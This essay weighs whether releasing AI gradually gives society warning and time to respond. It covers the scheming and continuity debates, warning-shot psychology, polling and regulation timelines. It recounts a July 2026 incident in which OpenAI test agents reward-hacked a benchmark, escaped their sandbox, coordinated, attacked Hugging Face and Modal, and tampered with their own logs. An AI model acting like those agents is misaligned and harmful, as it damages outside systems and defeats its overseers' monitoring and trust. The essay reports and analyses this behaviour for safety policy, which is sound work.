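Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing that it can take over, to see what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that sees a real opportunity, and that being told about a weapon differs from building and understanding one. A good enough theory of how AI systems think might let developers predict the stronger AI's behavior from the weaker one's, but nobody could have tested that theory on an AI that could really take over. They also don't expect several superintelligences to police one another, because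 this too would have to work the first time.

Strong evidence from familiar conditions can mislead. Newton's mechanics, for example, made excellent predictions in many areas but fails at speeds close to that of light. Before anyone reached such speeds, the only hints of this were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator who banned an interstellar mission because of Mercury's orbit would have been right, but the decision would have taken a lot of courage.

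Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to robust tools and theories that AI researchers lack. Their argument assumes that gaining the ability to take over would change an AI's behaviour in ways that earlier tests can't reveal, though it doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. A comment quoted under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* disputes that assumption, arguing that new conditions are a problem only if they differ in some way that matters. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

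### If capability grows in small steps

That discussion began with a post by Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, who gives the fullest reply based on continuity. He argues that if capability grows in small steps, each system resembles the last, and what people learn from one should mostly apply to the next. OpenAI made the same assumption when it wrote in 2025 that deployment helps safety if AI progress is continuous.

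In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak replaces the single Bob with a long series of Bobs. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and others might run a town and then a province. The last Bob could surprise everyone only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still failing at many other tasks. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects increasingly large accidents long before any AI could kill everyone. He admits that people might explain those accidents away, but says they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

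Yudkowsky answered that even if failures people can learn from lead smoothly to failures that kill the observer, people still have to generalise from the first kind to the second. Another commenter made this more precise using the idea of a *schemer*, an AI that hides its aims until it can act on them. Suppose schemers can hide reliably once their capability reaches X, and AI systems can take over once theirs reaches Y. If X is well below Y, researchers can catch and study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Smaller steps then only add more models between X and Y, all of which seem fine.

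If scheming AIs can't hide reliably until after Y, people will probably catch some in time. An AI that tries to take over too early may also give a warning. One commenter suggested that a system with a 10% chance of success might still attempt a takeover if it expected stronger AIs to come later. The systems most likely to give a warning are therefore the clumsy and impatient ones, which are least like those Yudkowsky fears.

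Taking small steps is also not enough to make the whole path safe. Suppose developers take ten steps after the point where a failure would be fatal, each with a 2% chance that their safety methods stop working. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If they instead take twenty steps half as large, each with a 1% chance, the total risk is still about 18%. Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if developers learn enough from each one to make the next safer, and that learning takes time as well as a new model.

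Christiano, who expects AI to progress more gradually than Yudkowsky does, thinks it could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, and possibly within months. Legislatures may therefore have too little time to respond even if progress is gradual.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the models of early 2025 in steps, but objected to OpenAI's expectation of smooth progress. He counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible jumps that had already happened. He most feared a jump in which safety methods stop working just as their failure becomes more dangerous, which could happen because the same growth in ability might cause both.

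Mowshowitz also warns that people who wait to see the effects of something that grows exponentially will respond too late. Barak says the length of the tasks AI can do roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, if a danger arrives when AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, people who react when it can do 40-hour tasks have one year to prepare. If they need two years, they have to react when it can do 10-hour tasks and still seems harmless.

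OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If each of four layers misses one dangerous model in ten and they fail independently, one in 10,000 gets past them all. But Mowshowitz expects that a model able to defeat one layer could defeat most of the others, so he would count the extra layers as perhaps one more chance to catch it. If the same skill defeats all four layers, one dangerous model in ten gets through.

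He concludes that releasing models in steps is worthwhile only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. Barak's position is compatible with this. A series of worsening accidents helps people only if some accident would be serious enough to make them stop.

### Whether people would recognise an alarm

A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is possible. Some people think an early one would do more good than harm. Scott Alexander imagined OpenAI making this argument, and Sutskever expected that just seeing powerful AI would have a similar effect. An early warning shot brings W forward, and it may also shorten R because frightened people argue less about whether to start responding.

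Yudkowsky (2017) denied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that any such event would settle the matter. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

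Yudkowsky thinks people who see smoke don't want to look frightened, so they glance at one another, and everyone's calm face reassures everyone else. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AI will produce plenty of warning signs, but someone will always be able to explain them away, as people did when computers won at chess.

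Experts won't provide the warning either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one three years later. A panel of prominent AI researchers once agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky then asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

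Yudkowsky adds a "law of continued failure", by which an institution that fails massively and obviously will not suddenly become competent at the next warning. He argues that an institution able to respond well would not have made such mistakes.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) agrees with about half of this but doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says, or that people need one. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real alarm also rings, yet the person sitting with actors stays put. In another demonstration, people who hear an alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace also considers a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to pay or finish their meals, although Grace isn't sure how much this explains.

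Grace thinks that concern usually grows without a single alarm. Evidence accumulates, and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking up, which makes it easier for others to do so. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it, so Grace thinks society should try to reduce that fear rather than wait for an alarm or give up hope of one.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a risk arrives, and cited the response to COVID-19. The history of smoking supports the objection, since concern took decades to grow. Even if Grace is right about how people come to act, they may act too late.

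### Getting used to incidents

A series of small scares could also teach people to ignore warnings, the opposite of what Alexander and Sutskever hoped for. Grace collected a few months of posts from people who were ignoring fire alarms at an airport, in a hospital and at home. One resident expected to sit through a real fire because the building's alarm went off so often. These anecdotes don't show how common the reaction is. In a graver case, hot gas damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights that returned safely, and NASA kept flying until a seal failure destroyed Challenger in 1986.

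It is reasonable to worry somewhat less after a harmless incident. Suppose people think it equally likely that AI incidents are always minor or that each has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. After ten minor incidents, they should lower their estimate of the dangerous case from 50% to about 26%. But this is correct only if the incidents could have become catastrophes. If the systems involved were too weak for that, the incidents are no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%. NASA's engineers were flying the same kind of rocket each time, but people who take comfort from harmless AI failures are usually thinking of weaker systems than the next ones.

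False alarms can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz worries that if people remember only that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 looked silly, they will be less willing to be cautious about a model that warrants it.

Developers can also become used to incidents. One commenter on Barak's post accepted that failures would grow along the way and said they already were, but said developers were making "one-off patches" without fixing the underlying problem. Another wanted safety failures on current models brought close to zero before anyone builds more capable ones. A third worried about that goal because a falling failure rate looks like progress even if developers have only made the failures harder to see.

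### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked other companies' systems. This incident is the best available case for checking these arguments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since gone on sale, played a smaller part.

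No person told the agents to carry out the attack. They were trying to cheat on the test, a case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others raised the same doubt but went ahead after another agent told them to.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They also tampered with the records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer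 did not check how the agents had found an answer, so the effort gained them nothing.

This closely resembles Wentworth's dashboard story, since the agents put most of their work into hiding a problem from the system that evaluated them. OpenAI found that such cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it.

The table shows how long the signs took to reach people who could act.

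| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for others | 0 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees messages and forbidden internet access | About 14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing | 54 |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break in | 59–62 |
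| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about an attack | 65 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 70 |

The warning existed about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or did not understand their significance. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. W was therefore 20 July for OpenAI's leaders, although some of their staff had seen the signs in May.

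Wentworth assumes that people can usually fix the problems they see. In this case, the people who saw the problem did not fix it because they were not the ones deciding whether to continue. This is an example of what Barak conceded, that people can explain away visible failures or miss their importance.

### What followed within four months

OpenAI's first real response was much broader than its repairs in early July. It locked away the model responsible, moved staff to security and alignment, and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it meant to deploy. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller ones had resumed. OpenAI now requires staff to monitor the models' written reasoning in tests and training like those involved in the incident. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within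 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Outsiders had to press for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes Greg Brockman avoiding journalists' questions two days after the announcement, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it, at 37 pages, on 26 August. METR and Redwood published their 91-page report the same day.

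OpenAI gave the two groups about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including their raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked the groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed signs in May and the week after 13 July, when the agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of both periods, which Forlini notes does not include the instructions the agents received.

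The wider reaction was also quick. The employees' letter on pacing appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement. Within four months, Amodei and Pachocki had called for a slowdown, Altman had accepted that developers might have to pace AI, and outside assessors were working at OpenAI.

The attack seems to have sped up a change that was already under way, much as Grace's account would predict. OpenAI and Anthropic had already called for international arrangements in June, and such a large letter probably took longer than a week to organise.

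There is also some support for Yudkowsky's account. Nearly a quarter of the letter's first signatories stayed anonymous. They were still unwilling to be seen signing it, even alongside hundreds of colleagues and, in many cases, with their employers' approval. His law of continued failure fits OpenAI's conduct until 20 July better than its conduct afterwards.

### What a warning from inside a laboratory means

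The warning came from internal testing of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so public release isn't necessary for a warning. Release might not have produced this one, because ordinary customers could have used the model for a long time without seeing it attack infrastructure. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to do so fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

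The case still gives some support to early release. Sutskever predicted that people would respond to what they saw AI do, and an actual attack drew a response from company leaders within weeks, after years of essays had not. But the public learned of the attack partly by luck, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company could have kept the incident private. An outside expert told Scientific American that some companies might have been less forthcoming. The case therefore supports requiring companies to report serious internal incidents more directly than it supports giving the public better models sooner.

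This incident is a problem for critics whose main remedy is to delay products, because the model harmed outsiders even though OpenAI had not released it to the public. Delay might still reduce the money and competition behind such research, but rules that apply only at release would have come too late to prevent this harm.

Advocates of slower capability growth can point out that OpenAI needed a pause to repair its defences and took one only after the damage. The company now accepts pacing "when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. But slower growth might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate is probably too favourable because OpenAI improved the monitors using what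 it had learned from the attack. A laboratory developing capabilities at half the speed would have been just as exposed if it had left its monitors off. Advocates of pacing could reply that people in a hurry are more likely to leave them off.

For the same reason, the incident is a poor test of Mowshowitz's fear that layers of protection fail together. Several layers were missing, so the agents did not have to get past them.

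The incident does not settle the argument between Barak and Yudkowsky either. It was a large, visible failure long before any AI could take over, as Barak expected. But the agents were careless, quarrelled over tactics and left a long written record, which a capable schemer would avoid. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This should help with stronger models if it changes what they aim for, but if it only teaches them which behaviour the monitors catch, the next model will look safer than it is. OpenAI recognises that future incidents may not resemble this one and says it wants methods that also work against unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Repeating the July test can't show whether it has found them, because the new models have trained on the lessons from that test. OpenAI would need tests unlike anything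 in that training, and monitors that its staff did not design with the July attack in mind.

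## Whether publics and governments respond, and how quickly

A team at OpenAI saw warning signs in May 2026, but the company's leaders did not understand them until July. A warning to a whole country has to reach many more people. The public and officials have to pay attention, someone with the power to act has to decide on a rule, and the rule has to come into force. Attention affects the warning date W, while the other two steps are part of the preparation time R. Early release could therefore bring attention forward by years without shortening R.

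### Public concern rose once

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Pew ran the 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out and the next one the following summer, so the rise from 38% to 52% took about eight months. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, even as AI became able to find serious flaws in every major operating system.

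Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a poll covering 32 countries, reports much the same pattern elsewhere, with attitudes changing little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is a problem for the argument for releasing AI in steps, which assumes that people will learn from each release. The first popular chatbot seems to have drawn most of the public's attention, with dozens of later models adding little.

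Answers to other survey questions have changed recently. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Semafor reports that nearly 40% of adults in that survey thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that in October Pew found a sharp rise in the share of people who expect AI to harm the environment and schools. People's reasons for concern can therefore change while the overall level of concern stays the same.

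The wording of a question also matters. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited American adults to see how much.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good, with a middle option | Nearly 40% | 9% |
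| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited, with a middle option | 52% | 9% |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the positive share falls from 34% to 9% when the pollster offers a middle answer. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Because the question mentioned this danger, the result doesn't show how many people would have thought of it themselves.

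*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The survey's margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew had asked a similar question in February and let people say they were not sure. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", even though 16% said they were not sure.

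Neither poll shows whether people dislike the speed at which AI's capability is growing or the speed of its uptake. AP-NORC asked about AI's development and Pew about its advance. In a poll reported by Fox News, 6 in 10 registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly as well. The answers are so similar that many respondents may not distinguish the two. A politician who wants to act on these polls can't tell whether voters want slower research, fewer new products or less AI at work.

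Voters also doubt that politicians will handle AI well. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But 63% of voters in the Fox News poll lacked faith that the federal government could regulate it properly, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on AI.

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries it covers. An international agreement to slow AI would therefore need support from governments whose voters see less reason for one.

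### Users worry less

Western countries are among the heaviest users of AI and the most worried about it. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use of AI was rising while opinions of it got worse. Experiments on individuals suggest that using AI makes people worry less, although these patterns could suggest the opposite.

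For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% had never used them. They randomly assigned 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and asked the other 537 to do the tasks without it. Afterward, the ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the other group to think that AI threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. The ChatGPT group was no more afraid of losing their own jobs than the other group.

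They did become more supportive of government help for others, particularly retraining. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the AI users expected to benefit from the technology themselves and wanted to protect people who would not. Using AI therefore increased support for adaptation, which can shorten R, but reduced support for limits, which can delay the danger date D. If half the population used AI and the effect lasted, support for limits would fall by about four or five points. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, because the researchers asked their questions straight after the tasks. The University of St. Gallen also cautions that the results come from a time when few workplaces had adopted AI.

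*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment from April 2023, in which some of the 220 participants talked briefly with a chatbot. The conversation reduced fear of the chatbot itself and of familiar uses such as medicine, but not of more abstract or speculative ones. It also gave people a more realistic idea of what the chatbot could do. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that by late 2025, American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%, whether or not they used it at work.

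A Pew survey found that only 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT by July 2023. If use reassures people, those users can hardly account for the 14-point rise in concern found in a separate survey. ChatGPT therefore probably alarmed Americans more through what they heard about it than through their own use. But journalists might have written much less about a chatbot that nobody could try.

Surveys taken after deployment can't settle whether using AI changes how people see its risks, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent users trusted the technology more and saw less risk. A developer that relies on users to notice dangers should allow for this, since satisfied customers will report a wrong answer but are unlikely to lead a campaign for stricter rules.

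### From concern to rules

The table shows how long governments took to respond to AI. Its starting points differ because some rules began as reactions to a product and others as official proposals.

| Response | Starting point | Decision | In force | Months to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | ChatGPT, November 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023, lifted in April | 4 |
| China's rules on generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 8 |
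| President Biden's order on AI safety | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 2023 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 11 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Political deal, December 2023 | August 2025 | 32 |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | Political deal, December 2023 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Grok's images, around January 2026 | In force as law, July 2026 | Applies from December 2026 | 11 |
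| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| State suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Filed June and October 2026 | Pending | 43 and 46 to filing |
| US federal law on frontier models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | None by December 2026 | None | More than 48 |

The European Union's AI Act has the longest history. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, so it did not suit systems with thousands of possible uses. Member states had begun to fill this gap before ChatGPT was released. The joint position they adopted six days after its release covered general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. The European Parliament added much more extensive duties in June 2023, and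 negotiators reached a deal that December.

Developers of general-purpose models now have to document them, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine violators until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were in the original proposal but will take effect last. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment became law in eight months, compared with 39 months for the Act itself.

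The same amendment shows that the EU can act quickly against a harm. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the amendment had not mentioned systems that make such pictures. Legislators added a ban on them, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). That was about 11 months after the scandal. But the danger had been visible for more than seven years, because in June 2019 an app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of women into fake nudes.

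California needed two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the worst safety incidents. SB 53 took effect three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Legislators had begun work before they saw the danger, so they did not need time to prepare a basic disclosure rule once that model appeared.

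### The federal government after the elections

Federal action in the United States has been less consistent. President Biden's order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws he considered too restrictive. Congress passed a narrow law in 2025, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them.

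Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, says that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is much more likely, partly because the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety did well. Trump would still have to sign any such law, and Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

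Even if Congress acts quickly, its rules may come too late. If it introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the rules would apply in January 2028. In September 2026 Dario Amodei feared that misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest. If he is right, the rules would take effect at least four months after such a takeover became possible.

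### Laws and the models they cover

GPT-5.1 came out less than 100 days after GPT-5. A company that released a model every 100 days would release about three more in the time a law like SB 53 took to go from introduction to taking effect. It would release nine or ten between the launch of ChatGPT and the date Europe's rules on general-purpose models began to apply, and about 24 between the proposal of Europe's rules on high-risk AI and their first application.

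Most new models bring no new kind of danger, so these counts exaggerate the problem. Capability growth is a better measure. If the length of the tasks AI can do quadruples each year, as Boaz Barak estimates, legislators who need 12 months to pass a law should write it for systems that can handle tasks four times as long as today's. If they need 32 months, the tasks will be about 40 times as long. A rule that names today's systems, or sets a fixed test for them, may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

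Legislators can avoid some of this delay by letting officials update the details of a law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. But agencies with this kind of power still need staff who understand what they are measuring.

For hacking, the relevant period was even shorter. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the day anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Every new law in the table took longer to come into force. China's rules on generative AI took eight months, and the others took at least 11.

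### Regulators and courts that already had powers

Italy's data protection authority was able to act against ChatGPT four months after its release because it could use Europe's existing privacy rules. It objected that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for using people's data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

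American regulators have also used existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2023. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a new investigation, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

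Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) describes their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

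These cases could show what a company knew and when, which outside research can't. But they are slow. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025, and the eight states sued about 18 months later. Courts may take years to decide what the company owed its users, and they usually can't act until someone has been injured. Lawsuits are therefore useful when some people are harmed first and a court order can then protect others, but they offer little protection against a danger that could do its worst damage the first time it occurs.

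Regulators' existing powers also leave gaps. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, but a model used only inside the company has no customers.

### Why new rules take so long

One explanation for slow government responses to AI is that legislatures are designed to act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that he thinks this caution is often justified because governments have grave powers. But he also writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

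Amodei adds that most policymakers could see only what AI did at the time, which looked like another consumer app. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that evidence could guide stricter laws later. After Mythos Preview, he called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He worries that policymakers' current efforts are at least a year behind the technology.

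Slowness can't be the whole explanation, since the same EU institutions spent 39 months on one law and eight on its amendment. Lobbying may explain some of the difference. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, TIME, 2023) reports that OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the draft Act in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A company that releases products partly to give governments time to regulate weakens its argument if it then opposes the regulation.

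Each of these decisions also had another explanation. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. The Commission pointed out that companies needed technical standards to comply with the AI Act, and that those standards were late. We can't tell how persuasive these reasons would have been without the lobbying.

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) emphasises uncertainty about AI's harms and argues that many state AI laws are too hasty. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for instance, wanted AI companions to remind users regularly, in some cases every hour, that they were using AI. Nobody knew whether this would help, and frequent reminders might lead users to ignore more important notices. Frazier recommends laws that include data collection on their effects and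 expire unless legislators renew them.

Uncertainty was not the main obstacle to government action on fake nudes. Governments acted fairly quickly on Grok's pictures, but the harm had been just as clear in 2019, when DeepNude appeared. The difference was that far more people had seen the harm by the time of Grok's pictures, and a large, named company was responsible. Uncertainty is a better explanation for the delay over catastrophic risks, where evidence from past harm is scarce and experts disagree. If governments wait for the kind of public evidence that moved legislators on fake nudes, they won't act on catastrophic risks until people have been harmed.

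Frazier's advice limits the harm from acting on weak evidence, because a mistaken rule expires. A company could also apply it to releases by promising to withdraw a new product after six months unless it had published what people had learned from it.

### Whether release caused the response

The best evidence that release matters comes from comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020, yet concern in Pew's surveys rose by only one point between November 2021 and December 2022. A free chatbot that anyone could try raised public attention more in eight months than selling access to software developers had in two and a half years.

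It is harder to show that ChatGPT caused the laws. Europe was already working on rules for general-purpose AI, so ChatGPT probably made them stricter and more urgent. Of the governments in the table, China's wrote new rules fastest, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. Chinese officials had seen what happened elsewhere, domestic chatbots were on the way, and the government already had rules on AI-generated media to build on. The new rules also required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which shows that a government can respond quickly for reasons unrelated, or barely related, to safety.

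Several later responses did not need a public release. Amodei credits Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, with making AI's risks undeniable to policymakers. The July 2026 incident happened during internal tests. In December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive networks to change their cryptography three days before Anthropic and OpenAI told the public why. No AI catastrophe prompted SB 53, which followed a report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto.

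Small groups of specialists seem to respond to credible evidence alone, while large parts of the public respond to products and victims. If that is right, developers can warn governments about the gravest dangers without releasing anything, because specialists are the first people who must act on a new cyberweapon or pathogen. But there are too few cases to be confident, and the later ones all happened after ChatGPT, when officials already took AI seriously. Officials might have ignored Mythos Preview if it had appeared in 2021.

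### Disclosure instead of release

A developer can disclose a danger by showing officials what a model does, letting outsiders test it, or reporting an accident. None of these gives criminals the model or brings in the customers and investment that followed ChatGPT's release. An announcement can still encourage rivals, so it may bring D forward a little.

Disclosure can be the better choice even if it is less persuasive than release. Suppose a public release brings the warning forward by 12 months and the danger by 6, which adds 6 months to the time available to respond. A demonstration that brings the warning forward by only 8 months and the danger by 1 adds 7. Release could still be better if hands-on experience shortened the response time, R, by a few months, which is plausible for schools and offices but less so for the agencies that protect power grids.

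Disclosure works only if people believe it. In the Gallup survey that Semafor describes, only 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. A company that announces a dangerous model can look as if it is advertising, and critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the flaws that Mythos found. If a model is released publicly, anyone can check the company's claims. Without a release, independent testers can do some of that checking if they choose their own tests and can publish the results without the company's permission.

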